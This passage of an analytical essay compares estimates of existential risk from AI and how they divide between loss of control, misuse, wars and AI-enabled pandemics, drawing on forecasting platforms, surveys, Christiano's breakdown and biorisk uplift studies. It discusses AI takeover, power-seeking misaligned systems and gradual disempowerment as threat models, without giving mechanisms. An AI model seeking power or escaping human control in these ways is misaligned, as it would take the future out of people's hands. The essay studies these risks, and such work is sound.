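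Metaculus also has an AI question with an explicit but-for test. The question is whether the population will fall below 5,000 because of events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the previous year. Forecasters gave this 2%. The 2022 tournament used a similar test for nuclear weapons. The AI question requires near-total extinction, so comparing it with the Ragnarök series can't isolate the effect of the but-for wording.

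Samotsvety, a forecasting group, deliberately counts a disaster under every heading it fits. In October 2024 Samotsvety (2024) published seven members' forecasts of disasters that kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. An AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and the war. One member explained a high forecast for AI with a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't:

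0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4

The member noted that the 70% assumed AI-powered wars would count. But in another comment, someone in the group was unsure whether AI-caused wars belonged in the AI row. If this was unclear among seven colleagues, hundreds of strangers on Metaculus have probably interpreted a vaguer question in several ways.

### The 2023 model, step by step

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) was an entry in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study of sceptics and concerned participants. The paper estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. It defines AGI as AI that can readily do every economically valuable cognitive task as well as a human professional. It first estimates the total chance of AGI-related catastrophes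 and then divides that total among the different kinds, so a higher share for one kind leaves less for the others.

They began by multiplying Metaculus's 38% chance of a catastrophe by its 46% chance that AI would be the cause. They then divided the result by 65%, a figure for the chance of AGI by 2070 that they took from a model by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher:

0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 0.17

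0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 0.26

This division is correct only if every AI catastrophe happens in a world that has AGI by 2070. But weaker AI might help start a nuclear war, or AGI might arrive in 2080 and cause a catastrophe before 2100. If 3 of the 17 points come from worlds without AGI by 2070, the result is 22% instead of 26%.

The second step was a scenario tree with four two-way branches: competition to build AI is intense or mild, AI's abilities grow quickly or slowly once it approaches human level, one AI system becomes dominant or several coexist, and the AI is aligned (it tries to do what its operator wants) or misaligned. The tree has 16 scenarios, each with a share of all AGI-related catastrophes. For example, the scenario with intense competition, fast growth, one dominant system and misalignment gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 12.6%. Scenarios with misaligned AI make up 64% of the total.

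For each scenario, the authors next estimated what share of catastrophes would come from loss of control. Their estimates ranged from 1%, in a world with mild competition, slow growth and one aligned system, to 70%. Even where AI is misaligned and competition is intense, they expected many catastrophes to come from people misusing systems they still controlled. Averaged across the tree, loss of control accounts for 35% of catastrophes.

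The last step was to judge whether humanity would recover. The authors counted a dystopia as unrecoverable if humanity had less than a 50% chance of returning to its earlier level within 1,000 years. They put the chance that a loss-of-control catastrophe would be unrecoverable at up to 80%, depending on the scenario, and the chance for other catastrophes at 20% to 55%. They set a lower ceiling for other catastrophes because they thought people still in control of an AI system would probably have some means of limiting the damage. The averages are about 63% for loss of control and 35% for the rest.

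| | Loss of control | Other AI-related catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable (existential) | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

(Some totals differ by 0.1 because of rounding.)

In the model, 5.7% is the probability that, given AGI by 2070, control is lost and humanity never recovers. The essay's notation mistakenly labels it as the probability of existential catastrophe given loss of control, which is 63% in the model.

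The model's 11.7% assumes AGI. Without that condition it becomes 0.65 × 11.7%, or 7.6%, which is the figure to compare with Ord's 10%. The paper cites Metaculus's 17% × 68%, or about 12%, in support of its 11.7%, but the Metaculus figure does not assume AGI and should also be compared with 7.6%. Even a close match would be weak support, because both calculations start from the same 17%.

### Numbers chosen by judgement

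The Metaculus forecasts affect the size of the model's results but not the balance between them. With the latest values of 35% and 25%, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe falls from 26% to about 13%. Existential risk becomes about 3.0% from loss of control and 3.1% from the rest. These are still nearly equal entirely because of the later steps, where the authors supplied every probability.

They acknowledge that these are best guesses, and that they can't analyse the uncertainty because they used single numbers rather than ranges. A modest change in one guess would make the split less even. If loss of control caused 45% of the catastrophes instead of 35%, existential risk would be 7.4% from loss of control and 5.1% from the rest. At 25%, the figures would be 4.1% and 6.9%.

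The first branch of the tree also has a correctable bias. The tree describes worlds where an AGI-related catastrophe has happened, but the evidence about competition concerns the world in general: the number of leading AI companies, the short gap between the best system and the second best, and government spending. If intense competition makes catastrophe more likely, it must be more common in worlds that suffer one than in worlds generally. For example, if intense competition has a 60% chance of occurring and doubles the risk of catastrophe, it would be present in 75% of catastrophes. Since the model generally gives loss of control a larger share when competition is intense, correcting the bias would probably raise the 5.7% relative to the 6.0%.

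The recoverability estimates matter even more. The paper argues that losing 95% of the population would be enough for civilisation to collapse, because the survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. But Metaculus forecasters in 2025 gave a biological catastrophe only a 7% chance of killing that many people, and a nuclear one 5%. If AI-worsened pandemics and wars were no deadlier than that, and civilisation could recover from anything smaller, the 16.9% chance of such catastrophes would add about 1 percentage point of existential risk instead of 6.0. Loss of control would then make up roughly 85% of the AI total. AI might well make a pandemic deadlier, and the paper expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders do, but to reach the model's figure, AI would have to make these catastrophes at least five times as likely to kill 95% of people.

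David Manheim doubted the pandemic argument in a comment on the essay. He thought that early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production would help against an AI-made pathogen too, and that it was unclear how AI without superhuman ability could do the most frightening things people have discussed. One of the authors replied that the risk of highly novel strains still seemed considerable, but conceded that they should have consulted researchers instead of relying so heavily on published work. If Manheim is right about defences, that is also a practical reason to count such a pandemic as a biological risk. But he also objected that the essay ignores cyberattacks, which would add to the risk from AI that people still control.

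### Mixed cases

The loss-of-control category comes close to the takeover-only rule. It includes AI systems that seek power and wars that automated military systems escalate without anyone intending it. A war that leaders deliberately fight with weapons from AI-run factories goes in the other category.

When a disaster fits both categories, the model assigns all of it to loss of control. In the essay's example, a misaligned AI system seeks power and damages people's ability to tell what is true, which leads to nuclear war. The 5.7% therefore includes some nuclear wars, and presumably some pandemics, that the instrument rule would not count as AI risk. The essay gives no figure for them. If they made up a third of the 5.7%, and the whole 6.0% also moved to other categories, the instrument rule would leave AI with 3.8%.

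The 6.0% may be too high under the but-for rule, because a war that AI makes more likely might have happened anyway. The paper cites an estimate of a 0.38% annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and predicts that AGI will increase it considerably, but doesn't say by how much. If AGI doubled the chance, about half of the exchanges would have happened without it, so only the other half would count as AI risk.

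### What the 46% was a forecast of

The model depends on the assumption that the 46% in the Metaculus question covers every catastrophe to which AI contributes. On that assumption, it assigns 65% of the AI total to wars, pandemics and other disasters in which people keep control of AI. But a forecaster who took "failure-mode" literally would have counted an AI-assisted attack under biotechnology and a deliberate war under nuclear weapons. If most forecasters did that, the 26% already consists mainly of loss of control, and the model subtracts disasters that were never included in it.

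Correcting this would greatly change the result. If all 26 percentage points were loss of control, the model's own 63% for unrecoverability would give an existential risk of about 16% from that source, nearly three times the published 5.7%. The risk from AI-worsened wars and pandemics would be added to this, and would have to come from within Metaculus's nuclear and biotechnology forecasts. The paper's conclusion that the two kinds of AI risk are about equal would no longer follow.

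Forecasts on Manifold are slight evidence that a question's wording affects the estimate. Forecasters gave a 32% chance to a question about an AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, which included misuse of AI. They gave a lower chance to a question about 100,000 deaths before 2029, which counted only AI acting maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. Misuse may explain only part of the difference, because the first question also counted financial damage and had a deadline a year later.

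### Moving the 6.0% out of AI

Taken at face value, the essay's figures put AI-related existential risk at 11.7%. If an estimator counts the 6.0% under nuclear war, pandemics and other headings instead, 5.7% remains under AI, or 49% of the original figure. Under the even-split rule, with the mixed cases left in AI, half of the 6.0% would stay under AI, for a total of 8.7%. The model doesn't estimate existential risk unrelated to AI, so it can't give AI's share of the total. But if such risk added 3 percentage points, counting the 6.0% under other headings would lower AI's share from 80% to 39%.

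Some outcomes on the paper's list would be hard to move from AI to another heading. Besides wars and pandemics, the list includes permanent totalitarian rule, a future locked into mediocre values, and competition between AI systems that gradually erodes what people care about. Few tables of existential risk have a row for these last three. They also need not kill anyone, whereas the Metaculus forecast at the start of the model covers only disasters that reduce the human population by a tenth within five years. Either the 6.0% consists almost entirely of deadly disasters, or it includes outcomes that the starting figure excludes. If a third of the 6.0% came from the slower outcomes and stayed with AI, moving the rest to other headings would leave AI with 7.7%, about two-thirds of the original figure.

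## Surveys and personal estimates that ask about AI alone

When a survey asks only about AI, respondents who think of an AI-designed pandemic have no separate category for biological risk. They can count it as AI risk or leave it out, and readers usually can't tell which they did. The same problem affects the single numbers that researchers give as their personal estimates of AI risk.

### Three versions of one question

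In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation did not mention risk, and participants could claim $50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that worried researchers raised the median by responding at a higher rate. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so the 2023 figures are the newest available.

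Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random. All three were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause or the deadline. The last column comes from the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
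| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The first question is broad. Taken literally, it covers a cult that uses AI to design a virus and a war that AI provokes, so it is close to the but-for rule. The last question is narrow and close to the takeover-only rule. If people's inability to control AI causes a catastrophe, then AI advances have caused it too, so nobody should give a higher answer to the narrow question than to the broad one. But the group that saw the narrow question gave higher answers.

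Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the means, which is about 2.7 times its standard error. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% and 15.7% and the same medians of 10% and 5%.

The medians make the difference look larger than it is. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. On the broad question, 47% of respondents answered at least 10%, and on the narrow one, 51% did. The median doubled because this small increase brought the share above half.

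The narrow question probably got higher answers partly because it names a mechanism. Psychologists have found that people often rate a specific story as more probable than a general outcome that includes it, because the story is easier to picture. "Human inability to control" AI suggests a specific story, while "future AI advances" could bring to mind better translation software. Some respondents may also have taken the inability for granted. Someone who sees a 30% chance that people lose control, and a one in three chance that this proves fatal, should answer 10%, but would answer 33% if they read the question as asking what happens once control is lost.

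Whatever the reason, the survey can't show how much AI risk lies outside loss of control. Subtracting the mean answer to the narrow question from the mean answer to the broad one should leave the risk from misuse, AI-driven wars and so on, but the result is −3.2 points.

The respondents were worried about misuse. About half of them also rated eleven AI-related scenarios for the next thirty years. Of that group, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. More of them were extremely concerned about this than about a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Concern mixes likelihood with severity, so the ratings can't be converted into shares of extinction risk. But they make it odd that the question that could include engineered viruses got the lower number.

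AI Impacts says it doesn't know which outcomes respondents had in mind. Some wrote in dangers other than extinction, and the group suspects that literal extinction is only a small part of the answers. The question includes "permanent and severe disempowerment", which brings it close to the definition of an existential catastrophe but means the 5% can't safely be quoted as the chance that everyone dies.

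### The same researchers with other boxes to fill

Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, little more than half the 16.2% from the broad question.

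The difference is hard to justify from the meaning of the questions. "Extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and assuming that such machines will exist should raise the probability. Respondents may have given "extremely bad" a lower probability because the form had other boxes to fill in. This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2022 the two means were much closer, at 14% and 15.7%. Still, it is a reason to be careful about comparing an answer to an AI-only question with a row in a table such as Ord's, because Ord had to consider ten other dangers as well.

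The effect of the format can be far larger. In a separate experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who first read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would put 5%. That is a good argument about the median, but it doesn't show which format produces better forecasts.

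Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the broad question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' 16.2%. People interested enough to attend are probably more worried than most, but the organisers had also added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap.

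### What people mean by p(doom)

Researchers often give a single number, p(doom), for the probability that AI leads to disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean an existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Definitions also differ on the cause. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces Wikipedia's list of these numbers as estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. Wikipedia's own definition, quoted in a footnote on the same page, is broader in both outcome and cause, covering any existentially catastrophic outcome that results from AI.

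PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a similar list. Its examples of doom include AI causing a nuclear war, and it warns that people use different definitions and often give no time limit. It notes that the number from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, refers specifically to AI takeover. Most of the other entries have no such note, so differences between the numbers may reflect different definitions.

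Even careful writers can change a number's meaning when they repeat it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Three paragraphs later she gives the deadline as 2030, which is less than half as far away. She also defines p(doom) as the chance that AI escapes human control and kills everyone, although the post she quotes doesn't describe how AI would kill everyone. Her main complaint is that no data support the figure, which is true of every estimate of existential risk, including the low ones.

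The mathematician Timothy Gowers narrows the label further. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) tells readers that he will use "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk, to mean extinction by AI alone. The shorthand is convenient in an essay on AI, but it makes AI's share of x-risk 100% by definition. Anyone who quotes him without explaining his usage will leave nuclear war and pandemics out of existential risk.

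### Christiano's breakdown and the timing rule

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI's board in 2026, published separate estimates in 2023 for the different things that "doom" might mean. He did so because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. The estimates combine as follows, in percentage points.

| What goes wrong | Irreversibly worse future | Of which most humans die within ten years |
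|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22 | 11 |
| Most humans die in other ways, such as more destructive war or terrorism | 9 | 9 |
| Other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 20 |

The ten years begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano defines takeover as AI systems governing the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. He gives a 15% chance that systems built by humans take over, and a further 7% chance that those systems stay under control but build smarter successors that take over.

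Christiano's "AI risk" could fairly be reported from this table as 22%, 20% or 46%, depending on the question. Takeover makes up 48% of the irreversible outcomes and 55% of those in which most people die, so counting only takeover leaves out more than half of the probability he gives to an irreversible outcome. PauseAI's list has him at 50% once AI reaches human level, which is close to his broadest figure. Buterin's entry covers takeover alone, so the matching figure for Christiano is 22%.

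Christiano's 46% follows what might be called a timing rule, which differs from the four rules in common use. It counts any irreversible disaster within a fixed period after powerful AI arrives, whether or not AI caused it. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI speeds up the world so much that something else kills people shortly afterwards, and writes of this case, "I wouldn't call this 'from AI'". He adds that the distinction may not comfort anybody.

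The timing rule would count coincidences that the but-for rule would exclude, such as an asteroid that happens to strike in year six. These hardly affect the total, because the dangers other than AI in Ord's table add up to 9 percentage points over a century, or about 0.9 points in an average decade. The timing rule can also miss disasters that AI does cause. If a small group used a weaker model to make a deadly virus before powerful AI existed, the rule would not count the disaster, because the ten years would not yet have begun.

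The 9 points for war and terrorism may also be slightly too high as an estimate of existential risk. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, and he said he had loosely equated such a disaster with extinction. Humanity might well recover from losing 60% of its people. If it recovered in half of the war and terrorism cases, the total would be 41.5%, and takeover would make up 53% of it.

Someone who replied to Christiano gave almost the same chance of takeover, 24%, but a total of 31%, because they were more sceptical that anything short of takeover could permanently derail the world. Takeover therefore makes up 77% of their total, compared with 48% of Christiano's. They also set aside 33% for futures that fit none of their categories. Neither person treats the numbers as precise, and Christiano said his had "0.5 significant figures" and that his answer might be 33% one day and 66%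 another.

His more recent estimates are mostly about takeover. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, he put the risk of AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. This is lower than his earlier figures of 46% and 50%, but it covers only one outcome in one year. His earlier 22% covered the same outcome over a much longer period, so he has evidently become much more worried.

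### A century of inventions in a decade

Christiano's 9 points for war and terrorism depend on the idea that AI would speed up technology in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue for this in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. So far AI has mostly assisted human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. Once AI can replace them, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's pace.

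Forethought's short summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine that every invention they would expect by 2125, if progress continued at the last century's rate, arrived within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly this even if AI never enters a loop of improving its own software, developers stop adding computing power in the near term, and efficiency gains slow.

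The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were less sure. The median respondent gave an even chance that the argument for a feedback loop is broadly correct, meaning that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. They put the chance of dramatically faster progress at 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at everything, and at 80% within thirty years.

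Political institutions would not speed up to match. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs were dropped. At ten times the speed, 23 years of technical progress would take a little over two years, less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI takeover and "highly destructive technologies" as separate challenges, so they don't add the new weapons to the danger from AI itself. Anyone making a table of risks, though, has to decide whether to count the weapons as AI risk, as a risk from each technology, or as a danger that humanity would have faced anyway and now faces sooner. Ord's rows for other and unforeseen risks probably include many of these weapons.

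Suppose that ten dangerous inventions lie ahead, and that each has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe soon after it appears. Without powerful AI, one would arrive in each decade from 2035 to 2134. With AI, all ten arrive by the end of 2044. AI changes the dates and nothing else, so the eventual risk is the same either way:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

| Forecast ends | Risk with AI | Risk without AI | Points AI adds (but-for rule) | AI's share |
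|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2044 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 | 90% |
| 2084 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 | 49% |
| 2134 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0 | 0% |

Under the but-for rule, AI's share can range from 0% to 90%, depending on when the forecast ends. Most forecasts end at 2100, which would make AI's share 39%, but that date has no special importance here. If powerful AI arrives at the start of 2035, a ten-year timing rule counts all 9.6 points as AI risk, regardless of the end date. The takeover-only and instrument rules count none of them.

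On the usual definition of existential risk, the long forecast seems correct and AI seems to add no existential risk in this example, because losing humanity's whole future 90 years earlier makes little difference to the size of the loss. But the dates matter a great deal for people alive now, since most of them would be dead before the later inventions arrived. A government planning for the 2040s should also care more about the 9.6% than about what would have happened by 2134.

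The example leaves out the most important question, whether the inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together. If haste raised the risk from each invention to 1.5%, because nobody had time to learn from the last, the total would be 14.0%. AI would then add 4.5 points, or 32% of the total, even in a forecast that ran to 2134 or later. If AI also supplied defences that cut each risk to 0.5%, the total would be 4.9%, and AI would have made the world safer overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about speed supports the prediction that the dangers will come close together. Showing that the total danger will be greater requires a further argument about how well people and institutions cope with haste.

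There may be little time to settle that. Christiano cites an OpenAI prediction that AI could fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess ranges from several months to several years.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Takeovers and new weapons are both sudden dangers. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger decisive AI risk, in which one overwhelming event, or a quick series of them, ends humanity or its control over the future. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over years. Manipulation erodes trust, insecure software leaves power and water supplies exposed, and economic disruption undermines governments. Society could survive each problem alone, but they make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society would have withstood causes a permanent collapse.

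Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe natural pandemic this century, which would have a 1% chance of permanently collapsing a robust society and a 10% chance of permanently collapsing one that AI has weakened. The existential risk is then 0.2% for the robust society and 2% for the weakened one. Under the but-for rule, AI is responsible for 1.8 of the 2 percentage points, or 90% of the risk. Under the instrument rule, the whole 2% counts as natural pandemic risk. Under the takeover-only rule, none of it counts as AI risk, because no AI system escaped control. A question that requires AI to have been substantially involved in the previous year, like Metaculus's on near-total extinction, could also miss this case if AI had done most of its damage a decade before the outbreak.

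The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were worried about these harms. Of the eleven scenarios, the spread of false information caused substantial or extreme concern among the most respondents (86%), followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Worsening inequality caused the same level of concern among 71%. Respondents could have counted a collapse resulting from such harms when they answered the broad question about "future AI advances", but it is unknown whether any did.

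A related idea, gradual disempowerment, does not require a collapse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who describe several parts of society each drifting away from human influence and control. Companies, governments and armies might hand one decision after another to AI because it makes them better or more cheaply, until people can no longer take the decisions back. The AI Impacts wording would count this outcome if it were permanent and severe. The takeover-only rule should probably count it too, since humans end up without control, but forecasters who picture takeover as a rebellion are likely to leave it out. Questions that count only deaths exclude it.

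## Forecasts of pandemic risk with and without AI

The but-for rule requires estimates of the risk with AI and without it, and most forecasters give only the first. The clearest attempt to give both is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of epidemics that people cause. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

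The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no assumption about AI and then under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% with no assumption about AI, and at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the generalists' answers were similar.

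The fraction attributable to AI follows from the two medians:

(1.5 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 80%

If both forecasts are right and the AI capability causes the whole difference between them, four-fifths of the 2028 risk would not exist without that capability. The 1.2-point difference is also a rough interaction term, because AI can't start an epidemic without a pathogen. The even-split rule attributes half of this difference to AI, which is 40% of the 2028 risk, while the instrument rule attributes none of it to AI.

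### What the 80% measures

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 8,000 times smaller than the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and AI's share of the risk could be very different for larger disasters. A model that teaches amateurs what virologists already know would mostly lead to more epidemics of familiar kinds. Human extinction would require a pathogen much worse than any known disease, and it is unclear whether the same model would help someone create one. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

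The 80% figure also excludes natural epidemics. If these had, say, a 2% annual chance of killing 100,000 people, the 1.2 percentage points from AI would be about 34% of the total epidemic risk.

AI's fraction of the risk also depends on the length of the forecast. If the two annual risks stayed constant from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 20% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. AI's fraction would then be 70%, because in many futures an epidemic would happen even without AI.

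The 0.3% averages over everything the experts thought might happen by 2028, including futures in which a model did match the virologists, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. If an expert gave those futures a 10% chance, the risk in the other futures would have to be about 0.17% for the average to be 0.3%, which would raise the attributable fraction to 89%. The baseline also includes whatever help people could already get from the models of 2025.

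The 80% figure could be too high, though. Anyone who learns that a model has matched the virologists also learns that AI is advancing quickly, and may raise their forecast partly because they now expect more automated laboratories or weaker regulation. If those changes alone would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1%, the virology skill would add only the remaining 0.5 percentage points, or 33% of the 1.5% total. The published forecasts would be the same, because a conditional forecast reflects everything people would infer from the news, which may include risks that the virology skill doesn't cause.

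*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* notes that only 46 of the about 1,500 experts the institute invited completed the survey, perhaps because the invitation warned that it could take up to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on the subject are probably more worried than those who declined. This matters less for the fraction than for the forecasts, because the fraction depends only on the ratio between them. If worried experts doubled both forecasts, the fraction would still be 80%.

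The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory work needed to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% in the same scenario with safeguards, in which AI companies prevented users from talking models out of their safety rules and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, so readers can easily mistake it for a fall from 1.5%.

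Safeguards therefore removed 68% of the risk in that scenario. That figure is the combined effect of two measures, and one of them, the screening of orders, is a control on biotechnology that would also stop some attackers who had never used a chatbot. The medians don't show how much of the reduction comes from making AI safer.

### What happened when a model passed the test

AI models had reached the capability behind the 1.5% forecast by the time the study came out. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model could match a group of top virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. The institute thinks models had probably reached a second capability on its list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

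Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the forecast for 2028 should now be around 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed another sample after the test result, the median was still 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The event in this survey was also slightly easier to meet, since either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage would count. The two samples may have differed in other ways, and some of the 77 forecasters may not have known about o3. Still, the comparison suggests that people give a test score more weight when they imagine it than after it has happened.

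There were already reasons to doubt that AI models' test scores predict epidemics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., December 2024) reviewed research on language models as a source of information for attackers and on specialised AI tools for biology. It found that the existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. The models it assessed are now two years old, but researchers are still studying the gap between tests and the real world. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a new review of how far the tests are from an estimate of actual risk.

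A randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, came closer to measuring how much AI actually helps. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three of the most important tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI. The median forecaster had predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI. Virologists' predictions were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

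After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn large numbers of beginners into competent virologists. But those percentages amount to roughly five successful people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, even a doubling of the success rate. People with a few years of training might also gain more from AI than novices do, and today's models are far more capable than the ones in the trial.

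Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to imagine that someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. The median forecast for the risk of a major outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. With the 0.3% forecast as the baseline, the fractions attributable to AI in the other two cases are 57% and 77%. These are probably better estimates of AI's contribution than the 80%, because both sides of each comparison assume a trial result, but they are still conditional forecasts. The forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, AI would add little risk this decade, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting how fast AI improves.

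The survey defined "human-caused" to include accidents, such as laboratory leaks. An accident that AI made possible is neither misuse nor takeover, so a table with only those two AI categories omits it. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that the omission is serious. As AI makes biological work faster and cheaper, more people will attempt it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training and no wish to hurt anyone. Under the but-for rule, a leak counts as AI risk if the laboratory couldn't have done the work without AI.

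### Righetti's model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to convert the results of AI companies' capability tests into a number of expected deaths. The report covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start deliberately, so it leaves out states and accidents.

The model has six inputs. For each of three groups, from people with a doctorate in laboratory biology to the general population, Righetti estimates:

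- the number of people in the group (A)
- the fraction with the technical ability to make a virus (L)
- the fraction who would be caught or stopped (O)
- the fraction who would try in a given year (R)
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (E)
- the number of deaths if it does (D)

For small probabilities, the annual risk is approximately the following product, added up over the groups:

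A × L × (1 − O) × R × E

Multiplying by D gives expected deaths. Righetti enters a range for each input and runs simulations, so the published results differ from the product of the central values.

The model includes AI's effect once AI both raises the share of science graduates with the necessary laboratory skill by 10 percentage points and helps produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

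Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without the two capabilities and 0.6% with them. The next table compares these results with the institute's.

| Forecast | Annual risk at baseline | Annual risk with the AI capability | Fraction attributable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
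| Follow-up, if 25% of novices with AI succeed | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |
| Follow-up, if 50% of novices with AI succeed | 0.3% | 1.3% | 77% |
| Lone attackers, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% |
| Lone attackers, reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 83% |

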